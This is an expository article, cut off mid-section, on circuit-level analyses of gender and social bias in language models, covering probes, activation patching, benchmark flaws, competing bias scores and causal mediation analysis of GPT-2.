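# Circuit-level analyses of social bias and stereotyping in language models

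## Social bias and the internal parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. It learns those probabilities from very large collections of human writing, and it also learns grammar, facts, and associations between social groups and occupations, traits and judgements. Since 2020, researchers have tried to find the internal parts that produce these associations and to change them without changing the rest of the model. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Most of it concerns English text, the contrast between male and female, and open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 0.1 to 30 billion parameters.

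### What a stereotype looks like in a model

The usual example is the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that". It doesn't give the nurse's gender, so the next word could be either "she" or "he". In the worked example in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), the model assigns "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

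Social bias here means a systematic difference in a model's outputs or internal states that depends on a person's social group when the group is irrelevant to the task. Linking "nurse" to "she" reflects stereotypical gender, which rests on social expectation, while linking "mother" to "she" reflects definitional gender, because being female is part of the word's meaning. A model that preferred "he" after "The mother said that" would be worse at English without being any fairer.

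Newer models show the same pattern. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for a range of occupations in ten models, and for "nurse" it is "she" in nine of them. In the tenth it is "he", but it is also "he" for librarian, secretary and receptionist, so that model seems to default to male pronouns rather than to be free of bias. In *ProText* (2026), models worked from texts that used "they" or no pronoun at all, and they added gendered pronouns, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. The stereotype can even override a pronoun given in the text. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), models continued stories that began with "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but a noticeable minority made the nurse a woman, typically by introducing a male protagonist and making the nurse a separate female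 character.

A model's lean towards "she" for nurses could be defended as accurate, since most nurses are women. Van der Wal (2026) gives two replies in *Taking a Step Back*. The first is that training text overrepresents some voices and carries historical inequities. The second is that when a model answers millions of people, its outputs help to form expectations as well as reflect them. The defence still has some force when the prompt gives no clue about gender, because a guess from base rates is then reasonable, but it has much less when the text already contains "his".

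### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describe a transformer's parts in much the same way. The sentence about the nurse can illustrate the computation from start to finish.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a large table to get its embedding, a vector (an ordered list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At this stage, "nurse" has the same embedding in every sentence.

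From there each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it twice, first with the output of its attention heads and then with the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that the earlier heads and MLPs have added. Researchers can therefore study the components (the parts they can measure or change separately) one at a time and ask how much each contributes to a prediction. The equation leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector in real layers and which analyses usually treat as a minor correction.

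Attention heads are the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. Each head's query and key weights determine how relevant each earlier position is to the current one. Its value and output weights determine what the head copies from the relevant positions and adds to the current vector. In the example, the next word depends on the vector at the final token, "that", so any influence "nurse" has on the choice between "she" and "he" must reach the final position through attention heads, either directly or by way of other positions.

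The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which Zhang and colleagues describe as a pair of weight vectors, a key and a value. The more closely the residual stream matches the key, the higher the neuron's activation, a number that scales the value vector the neuron adds to the stream. For example, a neuron's key might match caring professions and its value might push towards female pronouns. Real neurons are seldom this specific, and many respond to several unrelated concepts. This is one reason some researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

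After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "that" with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, including the 22.4% for "she" and the 3.1% for "he".

The stereotype could enter at several points. It could already be in the embedding of "nurse". An early MLP could add it at the position of "nurse", a few heads could carry it forward, or a late MLP could raise the score of "she" just before the output. Each of these could also contribute a little.

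### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

The older way to search is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To look for gender, a researcher records the activations at many occupation words, labels each word by its stereotypical gender, and trains the probe on some of the words. If the probe does well on the remaining words, the activations contain information about gender.

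The internal parts of a language model may contain social bias that the model never uses. The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network in which information goes unused in this way. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units, which compute *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, yet setting that unit to zero would leave the output at 9.

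Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, and notes that early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find. Studies that later tested this assumption disagree. One study of subject-verb agreement concluded that probes can identify features that the model uses. Another, which removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations, concluded that probes do not always identify such features. Van der Wal points out that a probe may detect gender information that has no causal role in biased outputs. It may also miss gender information that does influence those outputs, because that information is spread across many parts of the model.

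Showing use requires an intervention. The researcher changes something inside the model while it runs and watches the output.

Ablation disables a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If this shrinks the gap between the model's scores for "she" and "he", the component was contributing to that gap.

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, such as "The man said that", stores one component's activation, and inserts it at the same place in a run on "The nurse said that", leaving the rest of the computation to proceed as normal. Barez and colleagues measure a component's importance as *M*(original run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is a number computed from the output, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". A large difference means that the component carries information that distinguishes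 the nurse from the man and that the rest of the network uses it.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to shift the model's output in a chosen way. Commonly, this vector is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on a contrasting set, multiplied by a strength factor and added every time the model runs.

Interventions give better evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. Transformers often compute the same thing along more than one path, so a component may matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because another path can make up for its loss. If a steering vector reliably changes the output, its direction has causal influence, but Barez and colleagues warn that the vector may work by disturbing several features at once or through a path that the model does not normally use.

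### How the question arose from word embeddings

Researchers were looking for gender inside language technology before most of these tools existed. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a widely used set of word embeddings, built from Google News articles, that gave each of 3 million words and phrases a fixed vector of 300 numbers. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a result close to that of subtracting "queen" from "king", which is why the embeddings can solve analogy puzzles. Subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives a result close to that of subtracting "woman" from "man".

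To measure gender more robustly, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, including she/he, woman/man and mother/father, and computed the difference within each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them, and they took this as the gender direction. They then ranked occupations along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. The positions correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of which jobs people stereotype (rank correlation 0.51).

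A direction is something that one can subtract. The debiasing method first separates words that are gendered by definition from all the others. It started from 218 such words, taken from dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449. The method then treats the two groups differently:

- For every neutral word, it removes the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction and rescales what is left to its former length. "Nurse" then sits exactly as far towards "she" as towards "he".
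- For pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, it adjusts both vectors so that every neutral word is equally distant from the two. "Babysit" is then no closer to grandmother.

This worked by the measures of the time. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. "He is to doctor as she is to what" gave "nurse" before and "physician" after. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted one drawback, that making "grandfather" and "grandmother" symmetrical erases a legitimate difference, since English has the expression "to grandfather a regulation" but no counterpart with "grandmother".

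In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender bias remained after the subtraction. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings, excluding words gendered by definition, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. The classifier was more accurate, at 96.53%, on embeddings from a second debiasing method, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate while the embeddings are being learned.

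This happens because subtracting one direction changes how far each word lies from "he" and "she" but barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The earlier evaluation missed most of this because it mainly measured bias along the direction that the method removed. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a good indicator of the bias but does not determine it.

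Gonen and Goldberg's classifier is a probe, so it shows that gender information survived, but not that any system used it. They argue that a program that sorts résumés could easily do so by learning to favour some stereotypically male words and then generalizing to others, even without access to "he" or "she". They did not build such a program. It was hard to go further with static embeddings, because a table of word vectors does no computation that researchers could intervene in.

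A transformer has internal components that researchers can study, so they can ask two questions that the embedding studies could not settle. The first is whether social bias depends on a small, identifiable set of components or is spread too widely for such a set to exist. The second is whether anyone can edit those components without other damage. Finding the components does not guarantee that they can be edited safely. Barez and colleagues stress that even after researchers locate a mechanism and confirm its causal role, it may not give them reliable control over the behaviour. For example, the heads and neurons that link "nurse" to "she" may also link "mother" to "she", in which case an edit would have to weaken the first link without breaking the second.

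## Choosing the prompts and the bias score

Researchers measure a component's importance as *M*(original run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is a bias score computed on a chosen set of prompts. Every localization result is therefore specific to that score and those prompts. For example, an attention head that shifts the model from "she" towards "he" after "The nurse said that" may have no effect when the model chooses between two job applicants.

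Vig and colleagues measured how strongly the pronoun preference responds to a change of wording (the total effect) in five versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. In GPT-2 Small, the effect was 112 on occupation templates, 0.25 on the WinoBias prompts and 0.10 on the Winogender prompts. They caution against comparing magnitudes across prompt sets this different, but the ranking of the models also changes. The smallest version has the weakest effect on WinoBias and the second strongest on the templates.

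### The main prompt sets

Occupation templates are the simplest prompts. Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence frames with 169 occupations to get 2,873 prompts like "The nurse said that". *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) used 320 occupations in frames such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", and 224 nationalities in frames such as "Afghan people are so". Templates suit localization because the answer comes at one known position. Their weakness is that they use only a few sentence frames to represent all of English.

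WinoBias and Winogender test coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. A WinoBias sentence mentions two people by occupation. Vig and colleagues adapted the set for next-word prediction, with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probability of "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, with the probability of "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer. A Winogender sentence has only one occupation with a gender association, and the other person is "someone" or has a role chosen to be neutral.

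StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain sentence pairs built from crowd workers' contributions, and they cover race and religion as well as gender. StereoSet usually keeps the group and changes the attribute, as in a friend from Vietnam who always brings "rice" or "pizza" for lunch. CrowS-Pairs changes the group instead, so that either "Terrance" or "Jeff" annoys the neighbours with loud rap music. For both sets, the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, and the ideal score is 50%.

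BBQ is a question-answering set. In its ambiguous half, the model chooses between a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one and a neutral one, which is that nobody can tell. Only the neutral answer is supported, because the text gives no evidence for the other two. For example, an item might mention a man and a woman who both applied for a job, and then ask which of them is bad at maths.

### Faults in the benchmark items

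One StereoSet item in the race category begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" (misspelling in the original) and continues with a sentence about an exchange student who stars either in art shows or on the football team. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from this item and reviews StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. Four of the researchers examined 100 randomly sampled items from each of the first three datasets and all 120 Winogender templates. They labelled faults in what each item was meant to measure and in how it measured it.

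| Prompt set | Items with no fault | Items with no fault beyond spelling, grammar and similar slips |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, two sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

These figures are the reviewers' judgements on small samples, and a stricter or more lenient reader would get different ones. But ignoring minor slips barely improves the figures for the two crowdsourced sets, so their problems are more serious than careless typing.

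Several of the faults would mislead someone tracing a circuit. CrowS-Pairs includes "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money", where the "rich" version contradicts itself. A component that raises the probability of the sensible version is doing ordinary inference. Another pair has a construction worker's "wheelbarrow" or "wheelchair" stuck in the gravel, and a model will assign "wheelbarrow" a higher probability because the word often appears near "construction". Ablating the components responsible would improve the bias score but make the model worse at English.

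Some faults are systematic, so adding more items would not average them out. CrowS-Pairs often uses "white" as the replacement group in the less stereotyped sentence, even where the original word was "poor" (18 times) or "mentally ill" (7 times). StereoSet mostly uses country names to test racial stereotypes. It also can't test the belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it compares "caring" with "mean" rather than mothers with fathers.

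Blodgett and colleagues also question the 50% ideal, which was never clearly justified for either set. Some of the "stereotypes" are true statements, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, and a good model should prefer those. Others are so demeaning that a good model should give both versions a very low probability, but a score that only ranks the two versions can't show whether it does.

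### Judging groups separately or side by side

Even a faultless item can give different results depending on how the question is asked. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing benchmarks into two forms. In the isolated form, the model answers yes or no about one person, such as whether a school that needs a maths teacher should hire Mary. In the comparative form, the model must choose between Mary and James, and they ask the question in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option. Their score, the parity gap, is the average probability of favouring one group minus that of favouring the other. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means parity.

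When the models reasoned step by step, comparison nearly always produced a larger gap than isolation. On RedditBias, a set of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the gender gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.13 in isolation and 0.75 in comparison. The difference between the two forms disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the answer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tweets in Standard American and African American English.

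However, the effect depends heavily on the reasoning. When the same Llama model had to answer at once, its gaps on RedditBias were about 0.18 and 0.22, and for some other models the comparative gap was smaller. Vig and colleagues and Chandna and colleagues both score the words that immediately follow a prompt, with no reasoning in between. Their results therefore depend less on the choice of form, but they come from a setting where Marcuzzi and colleagues found much weaker bias. The components they identify may not be the ones that produce the strong preferences seen after a page of reasoning, and Marcuzzi and colleagues can't settle this because they studied only outputs.

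Adding a neutral option further complicates the score. In the comparative form of BBQ, the ten main models chose "Prefer not to answer" between 80% and 99.7% of the time. When they did answer, nine of the ten were over 5 percentage points more balanced than they were without the neutral option. On StereoSet and RedditBias, the models declined much less often, and their answers were about as skewed as without the option, or more so. A high rate of declining is therefore poor evidence that a model has no preference.

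### Four bias scores

Vig and colleagues compute the ratio score by dividing the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one. For the nurse, this gives 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14, where 1 would mean no preference. The logarithm of this ratio is the logit difference, the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", because converting logits to probabilities divides both by the same total.

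The difference score subtracts instead: 3.1 − 22.4 = −19.3 percentage points.

Many groups have no equivalent of "he" and "she" to compare, so researchers use sentiment instead. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied bias between "us" and "them" with prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They took the most likely next words and looked them up in a lexicon that rates happiness from 1 to 9. Their main score is the total probability of words rated above 6 minus that of words rated below 4, and their second score is the first total alone. For a single prompt, either score measures tone, and it becomes a measure of bias only when compared across groups. Even then, "poor" counts against a nationality whether it is an insult or a description of income.

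The fourth score, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution *P* over some categories lies from a reference distribution *R*:

KL(*P* ‖ *R*) = Σ *P*(*c*) log [*P*(*c*) / *R*(*c*)]

The bias score is zero when the model's distribution matches the reference distribution. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) used a uniform reference for the gender and race that a model assigns to each occupation, but US labour statistics for the level of education, because some jobs require a degree.

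An example with invented probabilities shows how much the score matters. Three models complete "The dental assistant said that". *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) cites US labour statistics showing that 92% of dental assistants are women and 8% are men. The KL columns use natural logarithms and the two pronoun probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

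| | "she" | "he" | Ratio, she to he | Difference | KL from 50–50 | KL from labour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46% | 4% | 11.5 | 42 points | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Model B | 6% | 0.3% | 20 | 5.7 points | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Model C | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 points | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Model B is the most biased by the ratio but the least biased by the difference, which ranks model A as the most biased. The scores disagree because model B rarely continues with a pronoun, which keeps the difference small but doesn't affect the ratio. The difference reflects how often a reader would encounter the skew, while the ratio reflects the model's preference between the pronouns when it produces one. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one before subtracting, as Vig and colleagues do in one of their alternative scores, makes the difference and the ratio agree here. A tiny denominator can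 make the ratio enormous, so a few prompts can dominate an average.

Model A is heavily biased by the 50–50 standard but perfect by the labour-statistics standard, while model C goes from nearly fair to the worst of the three. No calculation can settle which standard is right. Labour statistics suit a question about who does a job, while the 50–50 standard suits a system that should not guess a stranger's gender. An edit that moves a model towards one standard will often move it away from the other.

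Shrestha and Srinivasan found this reversal in real models. Two instruction-tuned Llama models scored below 0.001 against a 50–50 reference and about 0.12 against labour statistics, which they describe as no bias by the first standard and notable bias by the second. Both results come from the same near-even scores, because a model that scores every occupation near 50–50 is about as far from labour statistics as 50–50 is.

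The near-zero figure may also be partly due to the method, which scores the loss on a whole sentence instead of the probability of one pronoun. If that loss is an average per word, a seven-to-one preference on one word of an eight-word sentence shrinks to about 1.3 to one. The near-zero figure does not rule out a gender preference in these models that a circuit analysis could find.

KL scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *DiSCo* (2026), a framework for measuring cultural preferences, notes that KL divergence is asymmetric and can be undefined when a probability is zero. Shan and Mueller measure it from the model to the reference, while Shrestha and Srinivasan measure it from the reference to the model. For a model that never says "he", the first direction gives 0.69 against a 50–50 reference and the second gives infinity. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language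 models* (2026) instead uses the model's own pronoun choices in a baseline context as the reference. That score measures how much the choices change with context, so a model that always called nurses "she" would score zero.

### The contrast input

Activation patching also needs a second prompt to supply the replacement activations. The method can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the second prompt determines what the experiment isolates. Researchers usually keep both prompts the same length in tokens, so that every position has a counterpart.

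Vig and colleagues replace "nurse" with "man". This gives a strong signal, but it both removes the occupation and adds a word that is male by definition. A component that only encodes that men are male will score highly, whether or not it contributes to the stereotype.

Replacing the group word with a meaningless token, as in "Abc people are so", removes everything the word contributed. The components that respond to this change may carry the stereotype about Afghans, or they may just detect that the word names a nationality or is familiar. Chandna and colleagues therefore also tried swapping in another group, using "Emirati" for nationalities and "broadcaster" for occupations because their models showed little or no bias for these words. This keeps the category constant and isolates what distinguishes one member from another. But these words are neutral only by the chosen score and for the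 models tested, so they need to be checked again for each new model.

Prama and colleagues used both kinds of contrast. Replacing "liberals" with "abc" tests what the identity contributes, while changing "We are so" to "They are so" keeps the identity and tests the group framing. The second contrast is closer to what "us versus them" means, but after "Consider yourself liberals", "they" could mean the liberals or somebody else.

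### Measurement errors that look like findings

Prama and colleagues chose between their scores and contrasts partly by how well a small circuit could reproduce each. They kept only the 30 highest-ranked edges (connections that carry one component's output to a later component) and measured how much the score changed from its value in the full model. The main score with the "abc" contrast usually changed least, so they used that combination for the later experiments. Choosing a measure because a few edges can reproduce it favours the conclusion that bias is localized.

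The comparison between the two scores also depends on whether the change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. In GPT-2 Small, on "we" prompts with the "abc" contrast, the main score changed by 0.168 and the positive-only score by 0.192. These changes are 61% and 49% of the full-model values, which were 0.277 and 0.392. In proportional terms, the small circuit reproduces the positive-only score better in three of the four models.

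The choice of score can also exaggerate or hide a trend across models. On WinoBias, larger GPT-2 models are more biased by both of the following scores, but the size of the increase differs. The ratio-based effect that Vig and colleagues measured grows about ninefold from the smallest model to the largest, from 0.118 to 1.049. With total variation distance, which is based on differences between probabilities, the effect grows only about 1.3-fold, from 0.358 to 0.456. Vig and colleagues repeated their component analysis with four scores and found broadly the same pattern of important components, which makes that result more credible than one based on a single score.

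The choice of prompts can also make the important edges appear unstable. Chandna and colleagues report that these edges change with sentence structure. For gender, one of their structures described a doctor who makes a mistake and is scolded, and the other described a doctor who performs a miracle and is praised. These sentences differ in meaning and tone as well as grammar, so the change in edges might mean that the bias has no fixed location, or only that the model processes blame and praise in different parts.

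Comparing a new bias score with an established benchmark provides limited evidence that the score is valid. Prama and colleagues compared theirs with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet on four models and found a perfect negative rank correlation for both "we" and "they" prompts. They interpreted this as agreement for "they" prompts, where a low score means hostile completions, and as a sign that "we" prompts capture a separate dimension of bias. With four models, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve. Blodgett and colleagues also found faults in almost every item in these benchmarks. Van der Wal borrows a broader set of checks from psychological testing, which researchers can run before tracing any model components. These include whether reworded versions of a test agree with each other and whether repeating the test gives the same result.

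## Tracing gender bias with causal mediation analysis

In 2020, Vig and colleagues measured how a language model's components contribute to gender bias. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate cause, called the mediator, from the part that does not. In Judea Pearl's standard illustration, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. Some of the drug's effect on recovery is direct, and some passes through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated a change in the prompt's wording as the drug, a component of the model as the aspirin, and the model's pronoun preference as the recovery.

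Causal mediation analysis is easier to apply to language models than to patients. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time, so they have to compare different people and make assumptions about how they differ. Vig and colleagues could run the same sentence through a model with and without the change, and set the mediator to the value it takes in either case.

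The conference version of this work, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, mainly argues that the effects are concentrated in a few components. The extended version adds two claims about how components combine and also tests models other than GPT-2.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The bias score here is the ratio score, "he" over "she" for the nurse. Let *y*(*a*, *b*) stand for this score when the prompt contains the word *a* but the chosen component has the activation it would have had with the word *b*. The unaltered model then gives *y*(nurse, nurse), and the three effects are:

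Total effect = *y*(man, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

Natural direct effect = *y*(man, nurse) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

Natural indirect effect = *y*(nurse, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues average each of these over all prompts. They divide by the original score because it varies so much from prompt to prompt. For professions that people associate with men, such as doctor, "woman" replaces the profession and the ratio is "she" over "he".

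In the worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the score is 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14. "The man said that" gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a score of about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6, or about 93.8 without the intermediate rounding.

Researchers use the indirect effect to locate bias. To measure it, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set only the chosen component to the value it would have if the word were "man". If patching one neuron this way raised the score from 0.14 to 0.15 (an invented figure), that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.15 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 0.07. To measure the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but hold the chosen component at its "nurse" value.

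### Separate experiments for neurons and attention heads

In the neuron experiment, Vig and colleagues used the prompts built from their occupation templates. They kept only professions that GPT-2 reads as a single token, and they excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress" and "waiter", from the total effect. They patched activations only at the position of the profession word. A "neuron" here is one number in the vector that represents that word at a given layer, so GPT-2 Small has 768 per layer. It is not one of the key-and-value neurons inside an MLP.

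The attention-head experiments used coreference prompts from WinoBias and Winogender, such as the one about the nurse and the farmer. The intervention changes the final "she" to "he", and the score is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring". The mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. These weights determine how much the head attends to each earlier word, not what information it copies from those words.

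The two experiments study different components, neurons and attention heads, but they also differ in their prompts, interventions and effect sizes. Any of these differences could explain a contrast between the neuron and head results.

### Total effects and model size

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. Results on the coreference prompts mostly support this, although the effect levels off in the largest models. Results on the profession prompts show no clear trend, apart from a much larger effect in GPT-2 XL.

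Most of the reported coreference figures come from filtered prompts. Vig and colleagues removed every prompt with a negative total effect, then removed the quarter of the positive-effect prompts with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 Small, this left 87 of the 160 WinoBias prompts and 21 of the 44 Winogender prompts.

| Model | WinoBias, filtered | WinoBias, all | Winogender, filtered | Winogender, all |
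|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled GPT-2 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.249 | 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.020 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.774 | 0.474 | 0.322 | 0.128 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.427 | 0.364 | 0.173 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.049 | 0.660 | 0.342 | 0.168 |

Without the filter, the trend with model size remains, but the effects are much smaller, and the distilled model's effect is close to zero. A filter that discards negative results will produce a positive average even from noise. GPT-2 Small with random weights scores 0.066 on WinoBias, more than the distilled model's unfiltered 0.012.

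On the profession prompts, Vig and colleagues report a total effect in GPT-2 Small of 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. They suggest the effects differ because society views women's professions more narrowly. However, the overall effect is 112, which is only possible if about 85% of the prompts are in the group with the larger effect, and the list has 130 male professions and 29 female ones. The two labels are probably swapped, which would make the explanation wrong too.

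### How few components are enough

Vig and colleagues patched groups of components together to see how widely the effect is spread. There are too many possible groups to test them all, so they used two methods to choose groups. Top-k selection measures each component alone and takes the *k* with the largest effects. Greedy selection starts with the best single component, then repeatedly adds whichever one raises the joint effect most. Choosing 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads takes 144 measurements with top-k and 1,395 with greedy selection, each over the whole prompt set. Greedy selection can account for overlap between heads, but it may miss a pair that only matters together.

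On WinoBias, patching ten greedily chosen attention heads matched the effect of patching all 144. The first six heads chosen were in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12 layers, which are numbered from 0. Across four sizes of GPT-2, patching 6–8% of the heads was enough to match the full effect on WinoBias, and 4–5% was enough on Winogender.

The three strongest heads in GPT-2 Small attend to different parts of the nurse and farmer sentence. Head 10 in layer 5 attends to the person whose occupation fits the pronoun's stereotype, which is the nurse after "she" and the farmer after "he". Head 8 in the same layer attends to the words that follow that person, and head 6 in layer 4 attends to the other person. In every model except the distilled one, more of the pronoun's effect passes through the attention weights than around them. The rest may come from the pronoun itself, since "he" could make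 "was caring" less likely regardless of the occupations.

Neuron effects were strongest in the embeddings and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers. In GPT-2 Small, about 4% of neurons together matched the full effect, and 57% of those were in the embeddings and first layer.

The experiment's design partly guarantees that the embeddings will appear important. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as replacing the word, so the embedding layer must reproduce the total effect. The informative finding is that a small share of the neurons is enough.

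Vig and colleagues note that many heads and neurons reduce the effect when patched. A small group of components can therefore be enough to match the full effect even when the remaining components have strong effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced one-at-a-time selection with a search that assigns every component a value between 0 (keep its own activation) and 1 (use the patched one). The search adjusts all the values at once by gradient descent, with a penalty that favours few components and pushes each value towards 0 or 1. In GPT-2 Medium, it found a set of at most 5% of the neurons with an effect of about 68 million on the profession prompts, compared with 116 for replacing the word itself. Such a set mixes activations from "nurse" and "man" in a combination that probably no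 real sentence would produce, and "she" becomes so improbable that the ratio becomes huge. A group's effect therefore doesn't measure its share of the bias.

Yan and colleagues also compare their results with the best of 1,000 random groups of the same size, a baseline that Vig and colleagues lacked. For a tenth of GPT-2 Small's heads on WinoBias, the best random group had an effect of 0.080, compared with 0.108 for top-k and 0.111 for greedy selection. For 5% of its neurons on the profession prompts, the best random group had an effect of 0.56, compared with 85 for top-k. By this test the neuron effect is concentrated, but the evidence for heads is much weaker than a reader might infer from "10 of 144".

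The layers in which the selected neurons lie also depend on the search method. In GPT-2 Medium, top-k drew more of its neurons from later layers, and the gradient search drew more from the first. The choice of method used to depend partly on running time. On WinoBias with the same model, greedy selection took almost 17 hours to choose 40% of the heads, while top-k took about 8 minutes and the gradient search about 5.

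### Whether components act together or separately

The extended version describes gender bias as sparse, synergistic and decomposable. Synergistic means that components have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For attention heads, the joint effect and the sum differ by at most 11.3%, so heads seem to work independently. The difference is much larger for neurons. In GPT-2 Small, their separate effects sum to 4.0, while their joint effect is 112.3.

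Much of that gap could come from the ratio score. The ratio is the exponential of the logit difference, so components that add to the logit difference independently multiply the ratio. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4% and do not interact. Their separate effects sum to 4.0, but their joint effect is 1.04^100 − 1 ≈ 49.5. If the separate effects on a prompt sum to *S*, the joint effect without any interaction can be as high as e^*S* − 1. The last column below gives this limit for a model that behaves the same way on every prompt.

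| Model | Sum of separate neuron effects | Joint effect | Limit without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled GPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 54 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17 |

The distilled model's joint effect can be explained without synergy between neurons. The other four models' joint effects exceed the limit, but the limit rises if prompts differ, because a few prompts with very large ratios can dominate the average. Neurons in the larger models may well interact, but this comparison doesn't establish that they do.

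The contrast with attention heads has a similar weakness. The WinoBias effect in GPT-2 Small is only about 0.25, and for changes that small, adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer. Heads might look just as synergistic on prompts with an effect of 112. Yan and colleagues patched pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 Small on WinoBias and found that some pairs had a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, while others had a smaller one.

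Decomposable means that the total effect roughly equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. This always holds in a linear model, but a transformer is not linear. It holds exactly when patching the component changes the score by the same amount whichever word is in the prompt:

*y*(man, man) − *y*(man, nurse) = *y*(nurse, man) − *y*(nurse, nurse)

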